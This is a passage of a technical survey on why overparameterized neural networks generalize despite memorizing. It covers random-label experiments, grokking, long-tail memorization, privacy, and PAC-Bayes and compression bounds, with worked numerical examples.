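Here a is the vector of d projection weights, and bⱼ and wⱼ are the threshold and output weight of hidden unit j.

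The proof starts by choosing a so that the projections xᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different. This is always possible. Two distinct inputs have equal projections only if a is perpendicular to the line joining them, and the directions excluded in this way for all pairs cannot fill the whole space. Number the inputs so that their projections increase, and place one threshold just before each:

b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ

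Fitting the targets yᵢ then means solving n linear equations, y = Aw, where the entry of A in row i and column j is max(xᵢ − bⱼ, 0). If j is greater than i, the threshold bⱼ lies above xᵢ and the entry is zero. A is therefore lower triangular, with positive entries xᵢ − bᵢ on its diagonal. This makes A invertible, so exactly one set of output weights fits the targets. The first equation gives w₁, the second then gives w₂, and so on.

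Take inputs 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and targets 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

0.5w₁ = 1

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1

The first equation gives w₁ = 2. The second becomes 3 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third becomes 5 − 9 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. With these weights the network fits all three targets, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem doesn't constrain its output at new inputs, which is 2 at 1.5, −2 at 2.5 and 7 at 4.

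The network in the proof is very wide, with one hidden unit per example. Zhang and colleagues show that a network with k layers can do the same with a width of order n/k. Each layer handles one block of examples, and the network then selects the output from the right block.

Other constructions need far fewer units. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that about n/d threshold units can fit any two-way labeling of n points in d dimensions if the points are in general position (roughly, with no special alignments among them). Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues observe in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) that four times as many ReLUs can fit arbitrary numerical labels. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 2,352 numbers each, that is 88 hidden units instead of 50,000. However, each unit needs its own 2,352 input weights, so the total is about 207,000 weights,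 twice as many as Zhang and colleagues need. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie prove in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) that about √n units are enough for most datasets if the network has two hidden layers.

A network can even memorize n examples with far fewer than n weights. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that about √n weights are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if no two inputs are too close together. The construction divides the examples into about √n groups and encodes the positions and labels of each group in the digits of two very long integers. A deep, narrow network then decodes the digits until it finds the matching example. Each weight needs about √n bits, so the total number of bits still grows in proportion to n. Vardi and colleagues prove that this precision is unavoidable. Ordinary training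 uses 16- or 32-bit numbers and has no way of arranging the digits like this, so the result describes what networks can represent and doesn't predict what they will memorize in practice.

### The solution gradient descent reaches in linear models

Zhang and colleagues used linear models to study how training without a penalty could still favor some perfect fits over others. Let X be a matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, each with d numbers, and let y hold the labels. A linear model with weights w fits the data perfectly when Xw = y. If d is greater than n and no row is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many w satisfy this equation. The curvature of the loss, which is often used to compare solutions, is the same at all of them.

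Stochastic gradient descent nevertheless picks out one solution. Each step uses one training input xᵢ and has the form

w ← w − ηe xᵢ

where e measures the error of the current prediction. Every step adds a multiple of a training input. If w starts at zero, it therefore always remains a combination of training inputs, w = Xᵀα for some list of n coefficients α. Substituting this into Xw = y gives

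XXᵀα = y

The matrix XXᵀ is n by n and invertible, so there is only one solution:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This is the minimum-norm solution. Any other exact fit can be written as w + v, where Xv = 0. Then w·v = αᵀXv = 0, so v is perpendicular to w and

‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

which is larger than ‖w‖² unless v is zero.

For the single equation a + b = 10, the training input is (1, 1), so gradient descent can move only along that direction. From (0, 0) it reaches (5, 5), whose sum of squares is 50, compared with 100 for the solution (10, 0). Belkin and colleagues point out that the starting point matters. From (4, 0), no step can change the difference of 4 between the two numbers, so gradient descent reaches (7, 3), whose sum of squares is 58.

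The equation for α uses the inputs only through XXᵀ, whose entries are dot products between pairs of examples. A kernel method replaces these dot products with another measure of similarity, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical images and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. The result is still a minimum-norm linear model, but in a much larger space of features computed from the image. Its prediction for a new image is the sum of that image's similarities to the training images, each multiplied by the training image's coefficient.

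Zhang and colleagues solved this equation exactly, without regularization. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel had a test error of 1.2 percent on raw pixels and 0.6 percent after a wavelet transform that picks out edges and textures. Regularization improved neither result. The matrix took up 30 gigabytes, but solving the equation took less than three minutes on a workstation.

On CIFAR-10 the kernel had 46 percent test error using raw pixels, slightly better than the fully connected networks. Passing the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters cut the error to 17 percent, and regularization reduced it to 15. Without regularization, the small AlexNet had 24 percent error and the small Inception 14 percent. So a model that fits every training label exactly and has no trained filters can come close to the test error of a good deep network.

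The minimum norm explains only part of this. Both unregularized kernel fits on CIFAR-10 have minimum norm, yet one makes almost three times as many errors as the other. On MNIST, the wavelet transform increased the norm from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error. Zhang and colleagues therefore call minimum norm "only a very small piece of the generalization story." The two MNIST norms belong to different sets of features, so they are not strictly comparable. But this is also a limitation of the minimum-norm rule, which selects a solution for given features and doesn't help choose the features.

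### What the experiments left open

The random-label experiments rule out explanations that depend only on a network's size or design, or on the worst-case behavior of its training method, but not explanations based on the particular networks that training finds. A network trained on true labels might have smaller weights than one trained on random labels, or separate the classes by wider margins, and a bound that used such measurements could differ between the two. Zhang and colleagues doubted that existing bounds based on weight size could explain their results, but they did not measure their networks' weights. Some theorists later argued that generalization did not need rethinking.

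A network that can memorize random labels does not necessarily memorize real ones, and Arpit and colleagues soon replied that networks treat the two differently. The original experiments could not settle this from training accuracy alone, because Inception fitted all 50,000 images with either kind of label, and its scores did not measure how much more it could have fitted.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later avoided this ceiling by training networks on progressively larger samples. They used 20 million synthetic images in ten classes and tried true labels, random labels, random inputs and a fixed shuffle of the pixels. The more a network's capacity for true labels exceeded its capacity for random ones, the better it tended to generalize. Stochastic gradient descent also fitted more examples than gradient descent on the full training set, which counts against the idea that its randomness helps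 by limiting what a network can fit.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that whatever makes networks easy to train cannot be what makes them generalize, since training remained easy when generalization was impossible. Belkin and colleagues found support for this in kernel methods. A Gaussian kernel needed 20 epochs to fit MNIST's true labels and 873 to fit random ones. A Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak instead of a rounded one, needed 4 and 7. Although the Laplacian kernel fit random labels far more easily, the two kernels had very similar accuracy on new data.

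The 2021 restatement by Zhang and colleagues repeated the original findings and defined effective capacity more carefully, as the size of the set of models that a training procedure can reach. It also surveyed four years of follow-up work, including tighter bounds, studies of implicit bias and evidence that fitting noisy labels need not ruin predictions. A full mathematical account was still missing. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published with the restatement, came to the same conclusion and noted that proposed measures of a trained network's effective number of parameters seemed to correlate only weakly with generalization.

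In the restatement, Zhang and colleagues also compared the situation to that of the 1960s. The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a linear classifier that adjusts its weights when it misclassifies a training example, much as stochastic gradient descent does. By the 1960s there was a proof that it generalizes if some linear rule labels all possible data correctly. Zhang and colleagues regarded their results on linear models as essentially an extension of that work, and they knew of no comparable theorem for networks with many layers.

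## What networks memorize and what they learn first

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) tested whether networks memorize real data as they do random labels by comparing the two during training.

### Simple patterns before noise

If a network only memorized, all examples would be about equally hard to learn. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When Gaussian noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. With real images and random labels, they varied somewhat more than with noise, so the network was still using some shared patterns.

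The clearest evidence that networks learn real patterns before they memorize noise came from training sets with partly random labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked while the network was still getting many training examples wrong, then fell as it fitted the random labels. The boundaries between classes also became more intricate. To measure this, Arpit and colleagues counted the validation images whose predicted class could be flipped by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. That count rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real labels to fitting noise.

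Regularization slowed memorization more than learning. On CIFAR-10, Arpit and colleagues varied the strength of several regularizers and compared how well the network fitted random labels with how well it predicted true ones. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on images altered to fool the network. It sharply reduced the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Zhang and colleagues had seen much weaker effects, but they mostly used regularizers at their usual strength.

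On MNIST, the best validation accuracy required a larger network when some training examples were noise, although classical theory would recommend a smaller one. Arpit and colleagues suggest that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the other examples. On CIFAR-10, they found that noise images also required a larger network, but random labels did not.

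Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found a similar order in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model that fitted its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images. They trained a model with 4 million parameters on n small grayscale photographs of faces. It produced good new faces after about 100,000 steps, regardless of n, and began to copy training faces after about 300n steps. Copying would therefore start at about 307,000 steps with 1,024 faces and at about 2.5 million with 8,192. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 faces would start copying before it could generate good new ones.

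The delay before the model started copying grew with the dataset size n even when every training step used the whole dataset. Larger datasets therefore did not delay copying merely because the model saw each face less often.

### What a network learns from random labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that a network's first layer learns some of the structure of images even when their labels are random. They proved that, for Gaussian inputs, training on random labels gives the first-layer weights, on average, the same principal components as the data (the perpendicular directions that account for its variation). The proof uses symmetry. Neither the random starting weights nor the labels favor any direction, so any preferred directions in the trained weights must come from the inputs. In experiments on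 CIFAR-10, the principal components of the weights and the data aligned closely whether the labels were random or true.

Memorizing random labels can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other images. It learned the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. The researchers had scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage, so the gain did not come from larger weights.

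In a simpler network, the researchers skipped the random labels and drew the first-layer filters at random with the same covariance. This recovered almost all of the gain. Extending the method to three layers raised test accuracy after 100 steps from 31 to 40 percent, but the lead shrank to three percentage points after 1,000 steps.

After training on one set of random labels, VGG16 learned a second set more slowly than from scratch when the scale of the initial weights and the number of random classes were changed. Its later layers had specialized to the first set, and many of their ReLUs stopped responding when the data changed, which left less usable capacity. Widening the network reduced this slowdown. On true labels, final test accuracy was lower after random-label training, even when learning was faster.

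### Grokking

Networks sometimes memorize their training examples before they learn the pattern. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, where x/y is the number z from 0 to 96 for which yz and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn how the numbers were related. It trained on half of the table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries and had about 400,000 parameters, or about 86 per training example.

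Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the table barely improved until step 100,000, then approached 100 percent near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization grokking.

The delay was longest when data were scarce. On a table of permutation compositions, when 25 to 30 percent of the entries were available for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, cutting the data from 30 to 25 percent would make generalization take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and held-out entries rose more nearly together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other methods. The network failed to generalize on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it did not generalize within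 the training budget even with 95 percent of the entries.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking can occur even in a linear model with weight decay. The earlier example of a + b = 10, in which training from (4, 0) leads to (7, 3), shows how. Suppose the true values are a = b = 5. With a squared loss and a step size of 0.1, the error in the sum shrinks by about a fifth per step, so after about 20 steps the model fits the equation closely, but its value for a is still wrong. Only weight decay can reduce the remaining difference of 4 between a and b. At a strength of 0.01, weight decay removes 0.1 percent of the difference per step, so shrinking it from 4 to 0.04 takes about 4,600 steps. Weight decay a tenth as strong would take ten times as long.

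Xu and colleagues' theorem gives the same dependence, so suitable training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. Two-layer ReLU networks behaved similarly in their experiments. But the division run that took nearly a million steps used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking. Other explanations include a late switch from nearly fixed features to learned ones, and the gradual growth of a structured algorithm in the weights.

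It is also unclear how common grokking is outside such tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and the setup slightly unusual. Xu and colleagues cite Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument that grokking may appear only in very specific situations.

In the a + b = 10 example, weight decay leads to the right answer because the true values of a and b are equal, so removing the difference between them does no harm. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) describe a case where weight decay removes part of the answer in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*. They trained a linear model to compute a − b modulo 97 from 3,763 of the 9,409 possible pairs. Its features were waves of different frequencies across the 97-by-97 table. One wave, which was always among the features, represents the target exactly.

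With 1,089 waves, the model got every held-out pair right. Accuracy fell to 91 percent with 2,401 waves, 51 percent with 3,249 and 18.5 percent with 4,225. With about 1.7 waves per training pair, accuracy was 7 percent, compared with 1 percent for guessing. It did not recover later in training.

The waves are perpendicular to one another over the full table, but not over a sample of it. As waves are added, more of the target falls in directions that the sample covers weakly. If μ is the strength of the sample in one direction and λ is the weight decay, the fraction of squared error that remains there after unlimited training is

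(λ / (μ + λ))²

Kam and colleagues used λ = 0.01. For μ = 0.001 the fraction is 83 percent, so the best solution under the penalty is wrong and training longer does not help. Accuracy started falling while there were still fewer waves than training pairs, so the ability to interpolate did not cause the drop. The experiments cover one simple target at one strength of weight decay, and Kam and colleagues expect the delayed generalization to return as weight decay approaches zero.

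### Why rare examples may have to be memorized

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that stopping training after a network has learned patterns but before it memorizes anything would raise the error on many real datasets. The reason is that these datasets have a long tail: many subgroups that are individually rare but together make up a substantial share of cases.

Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs includes one kakapo, a flightless green parrot, labeled "bird". If nothing else in the set resembles it, the network can classify it correctly only by memorizing its label. How much this helps with new photographs depends on how common similar ones are, which can't be determined from one example. If they make up 1 in 50,000 of all cases, about one more should appear in the next 50,000. If they make up 1 in 5 million, the expected benefit of memorizing is a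 hundredth as large.

Suppose there are 1,000 subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000, and 10,000 more, each with a frequency of 1 in 5 million. About 368 of the more common subgroups and 99 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once in the training set. A network that gets all 467 wrong has an extra error of about 0.74 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 368. Memorizing the other 99 would barely reduce the error, but a single example doesn't reveal how common its subgroup is, so the best policy is to memorize them all.

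Feldman's theorem puts a price on each example that appears once and that the network fails to fit. With n training examples, if α is the frequency of a subgroup and E averages over the possible frequencies, the price is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

This is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. Feldman's main numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This expected frequency is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, failing to fit those examples adds about seven percentage points to the lowest achievable error rate, which is about 15 percent.

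Wrong labels complicate the argument. If the single kakapo were labeled "frog", the network could not detect the mistake. Memorizing a label is still the best choice as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative. But in a common subgroup, the other examples reveal the right answer, and memorizing a wrong label can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that memorizing may hurt when the noise rate is high.

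Feldman's theorem assumes that a network cannot predict a subgroup well before seeing an example of it. Memorizing helps less the more the network can reuse features learned from other subgroups. But the argument still explains why accurate networks fit rare examples. Research on harmless interpolation shows that fitting noise need not hurt, but methods that don't interpolate do at least as well in the problems studied.

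Arpit and colleagues found that dropout reduced memorization with little harm to performance. Feldman argues that this does not show memorization is unnecessary, because nearly all of their regularized networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78 percent. The networks must therefore have memorized many labels that they could not have predicted otherwise.

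### Measuring memorization one example at a time

Feldman defines how far a training method A memorizes the label of example i in a dataset S as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct on i after training on S] − Pr[correct on i after training on S without i]

A photograph's memorization score is 0.7 if networks that train on it classify it correctly 90 percent of the time and networks that never see it do so 20 percent of the time. The average score over examples and datasets equals the expected generalization gap. The small Inception network's 14-point gap on true labels therefore suggests an average score of about 0.14, and its 90-point gap on random labels suggests about 0.9.

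Removing each of 50,000 images in turn, and retraining enough times for a reliable estimate, would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 4,000 networks each on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on ImageNet. Each network used a random 70 percent of the training data, so many networks had seen any given image and many had not. Feldman and Zhang measured a training image's influence on a test image in the same way, as the change in accuracy on the test image when the training image is included.

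About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Images with high scores were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones. Removing all the high-scoring images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest but striking, because many of the high-scoring images were mislabeled.

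If the long-tail argument is right, memorizing a training image should also sometimes help a network classify a particular test image. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images with a memorization score of at least 0.25 that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image.

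On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Part of the benefit comes from how the dataset was collected, because training images that raised accuracy by more than 40 points were almost always near-duplicates of the test image or from the same series of photographs. But more than 80 percent of the influences were smaller than that, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sources.

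Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorization happens in the last layer. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed unusual images near others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorize.

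*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the long-tail theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts its results as support for the theory. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) extend the theory, arguing that memorizing rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

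### Holding a rule and arbitrary facts

Some memorized information is useful even if it never helps with another example. English verbs mostly follow a rule ("jump" becomes "jumped"), but a speaker also has to know that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a mathematical version of this problem. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε its label follows a rule,

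y = sign(w⋆ · x)

where w⋆ is a fixed list of weights that the learner does not know. With probability ε the label is a coin flip, which represents a fact. The learner is not told which labels are facts. To the learner they look exactly like label noise, but Farné and colleagues score it both on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the facts.

A linear model cannot both learn the rule and memorize the facts well when there are many examples per input dimension. If it learned the rule's weights w⋆ exactly, it would get about half the facts wrong, because their labels are coin flips that match the rule only half the time. To store the facts, it has to move its weights away from w⋆, which makes it less accurate on examples that follow the rule.

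Extra parameters help because they can store facts without changing the rule. Farné and colleagues show this with kernel methods, which they treat as the limit of networks with ever more random hidden units. Let ρ measure the similarity of two inputs, so that ρ is 1 for an input compared with itself. In their analysis, a whole family of kernels behaves like

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the two terms. For two different random inputs with 3,072 numbers each, ρ is typically about 0.018 in size and ρ² about 0.0003. The linear term lets each example affect predictions for many others, which is how the model learns the rule. The squared term is close to zero unless an input meets itself, so it can correct the label of one training example while leaving other predictions almost unchanged.

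The best balance for a squared loss is

μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

With 10 percent facts, this ratio is about 0.94. At that ratio, a model without explicit regularization recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel in the family can. If the squared term is weaker, the model needs a penalty to learn the rule that well, and with the penalty it no longer recalls every fact. If the squared term is stronger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. A model with finitely many random units needs enough of them to recall every fact, and adding more improves the trade-off between recall and learning the rule.

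These kernels still learn more slowly than the best possible method. To halve a small error on the rule, they need about four times as many examples, while the best method needs twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate while also recalling the facts.

They also built a test from 6,144 CIFAR-10 training images, in which cats and dogs had their true labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. After training each network, they froze everything except the last layer and refitted it with different amounts of regularization. With random, untrained features, the setting that best separated new cats from dogs gave the wrong labels for many of the training cars. A trained four-layer convolutional network reproduced all the cars' labels at its best setting. The experiment does not show that depth was the reason. Its task may also be easier than the one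 in the mathematical model, because cars look unlike cats and dogs, whereas the facts in the model come from the same inputs as the rule.

Power and colleagues had found something similar when they gave random answers to some training entries in an arithmetic table. The network always memorized the wrong entries, yet up to 1,000 of them did little harm to its answers on the rest of the table. With 2,000 or 3,000 wrong entries, it needed much more data to generalize.

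### Privacy of the training data

A network that memorizes its training data can reveal it. Feldman and Zhang point to membership inference attacks, which use a network's outputs to infer whether a particular record was in its training set. Bonnaire and colleagues cite evidence that the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce a non-negligible portion of their training images. If the long-tail argument is right, unusual records are probably most at risk, because a network cannot predict them from the others and has to memorize them.

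Differential privacy limits this risk by adding randomness to training. In its basic form, a guarantee with parameter ε means that adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Suppose a network that never saw a record would predict its label correctly with probability 0.1. With ε = 1, including the record can raise that probability to at most about 0.27, so the record's memorization score can be at most about 0.17.

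If accuracy depends on memorizing rare examples, this protection will reduce it. Feldman cites a 2017 experiment in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST, and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy falls most for groups with few examples, so the people whose records most need protection may also get the worst predictions. The Rules-and-Facts model does not separate facts a network should keep from personal details it should not, and Farné and colleagues leave that distinction to future work.

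## Attempts to prove that such networks generalize

The random-label experiments did not rule out guarantees based on measurements of the trained network. From 2017 on, theorists tried the size of the weights relative to the margins, the amount of random change the weights can undergo without much loss of accuracy, and the length of the network's shortest description. A useful guarantee has to put the error below the level of guessing, and it should rise and fall with the actual error.

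### Norm and margin bounds

A network's margin on a training example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin is wide, a slightly different input would probably get the same prediction. But margins also depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight in a five-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies every score, and so every margin, by 32 without changing any predictions.

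Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, corrected for this by dividing margins by a measure of how strongly the network can amplify its inputs. For layer i, let sᵢ be the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Let bᵢ be the total distance of its units' incoming weights from reference values chosen in advance, often zero. For a ReLU network with L layers, the measure is

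R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

With n training examples of typical length B, they proved that for any margin γ, leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for unlucky samples,

true error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + B·R / (γ√n)

Doubling the weights of the five-layer network also multiplies R by 32, so R/γ stays the same. The number of units matters only through a logarithm.

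Bartlett and colleagues then trained AlexNet without regularization on CIFAR-10. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after the correction, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. MNIST, an easier task, had much larger corrected margins than CIFAR-10. So the measure tracks the difficulty of the task, unlike the parameter count. They used it for such comparisons and did not offer a guaranteed error rate.

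The bound can grow as training data are added, even while test error falls. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes m, one example per step, until 99 percent of the examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43). But with more data the weights also moved further from their starting values, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. As a result, this bound and a similar one grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts test error by 63 percent but makes the bound almost five times larger.

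Larger batches reduced the problem. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan also considered the milder explanation that margins are unusual only close to the training examples, but found no strong evidence for it.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They had started with the best available norm bounds for ReLU networks, but these were vacuous on real data.

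Their method uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee due to David McAllester. It applies to a randomized network, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for every prediction. Before seeing the data, one also chooses a reference distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of m examples, every Q satisfies

true error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)))

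KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. If P and Q each consist of an independent bell curve for every weight, the divergence is a sum over weights. A weight adds nothing if its curve is the same in Q as in P, and about 1.8 if its curve in Q has the same center but a tenth of the spread. The penalty therefore depends on how precisely training has to set the weights, and millions of loosely set weights can add little to it.

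Dziugaite and Roy suspected that stochastic gradient descent finds good solutions only where a large region of nearby solutions is almost as good. To map that region, they started from a trained network, gave each weight its own center and spread, and used gradient descent to adjust both to minimize the bound. In 2001 Langford and Caruana had tried something similar on networks with two hidden units, but they adjusted one weight at a time, which does not work in a large network because a single weight often has a negligible effect.

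On a two-class version of MNIST, the bounds on the error rate were between 16 and 22 percent for several network designs, while held-out images gave an upper limit of about 3 percent. The bounds are loose, but they prove that the networks learned something, since guessing would be wrong half the time. However, they apply to the randomized network, whose weights the optimization has also shifted, not to the network that ordinary training produced.

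A made-up example shows how precisely such a bound allows the weights to be set. Suppose there are 50,000 examples, δ is 0.05, the randomized network has 3 percent training error and the divergence is 5,000. The formula above gives a bound of 25 percent, and a tighter version of the theorem gives 17 percent. A divergence of 5,000 is enough to narrow about 2,800 weights to a tenth of their original spread, provided all the others stay as they were in P.

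### Compression bounds

Only 2^k different files have k bits, so few networks can have short files. Compression bounds use this fact. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a simple version, the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

- h is any network from a list that may be infinitely long;
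- R(h) is its average loss on new cases, and R̂(h) its average loss on the n training examples;
- Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, which is 1 for an error rate;
- P(h) is a weight given to h before seeing the data, and the weights of all networks add up to at most 1;
- δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with a single network h, chosen before seeing the training data. The probability that its training loss understates its true loss by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the second term of the bound. The failure probabilities of all the networks add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for whichever network training produces. If P gives equal weight to every network in a finite list, this is essentially the classical bound for a finite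 class.

To favor short descriptions, choose a file format in advance and give a network with a file of C bits a weight for which

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C

The last part covers the cost of specifying the file's length. For the 1.65 million parameters of the small Inception network, stored at 32 bits each, C is 52.8 million. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the expression under the root is about 36.6 million divided by 100,000, or 366, and its square root is about 19. Shorter files do much better:

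| Description of the network | Bits | Second term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 million 32-bit parameters | 52.8 million | 19.1 |
| 10 kB file | 80,000 | 0.74 |
| 1 kB file | 8,000 | 0.24 |

A term of 19 is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A 10 kB network that fits all its training data has a true error of at most 74 percent, which is better than the 90 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. For a 1 kB network, the limit is 24 percent. The network would have to fit in a file of about 360 bytes for the limit to match the small Inception network's actual gap of 14 points.

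A network that has memorized random labels almost never fits in such a short file, because the file and the training images together are enough to reproduce the labels. The 50,000 random labels, drawn from ten classes, contain about 166,000 bits of information, so the file almost always needs at least 21 kB, which puts the second term above 1. Unlike VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, this measure can distinguish networks trained on real labels from networks trained on random ones.

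The best bounds come from combining compression with PAC-Bayes. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) proved, with 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. The small Inception network's measured error without regularization was 14.25 percent. Zhou and colleagues had already obtained non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet in 2019. A compression bound applies to the compressed network, so it doesn't guarantee the original network's error if compression changes any predictions.

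### A problem where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that norm bounds failed because they relied on uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to true error for every model in a class at once. Other theorists had tried to improve such bounds by restricting the class to models that training is likely to produce. Nagarajan and Kolter used the smallest such class. They excluded an unlikely fraction δ of possible training sets and kept only the classifiers that training produces from the rest. Then they constructed a problem in which the trained classifier is almost always right, but uniform convergence over even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

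Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m for m training examples. The noise consists of D random numbers, where D is far larger than m. Each has variance 32/D, so the noise's squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero, and each training example adds y times its input to the weights. After m examples, the signal weights are 2mu, and the noise weights are the sum of each example's noise vector multiplied by its label.

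The signal contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the score of any input. The noise contributes different amounts:

- For a new input, the noise has almost no overlap with the training noise. If D is 1,000 times m, it typically changes the score by about 1, so the score is around 4y and the answer is almost always right.
- For a training input, the weights contain that input's own noise, which adds about 32y. The score is near 36y.
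- For a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the score is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the answer is wrong.

Reversing the noise in a whole training set S gives a set S′ that is as likely to occur as S, and the classifier trained on S gets nearly every example in S′ wrong. Excluding one member of every such pair would exclude half of all training sets, but the theorem allows at most a quarter to be excluded. At least one pair therefore remains in which the classifier trained on S has a true error close to zero but an error of nearly 100 percent on S′. A uniform convergence bound must hold for this classifier on S′ too, even though nobody would train on S and test on S′.

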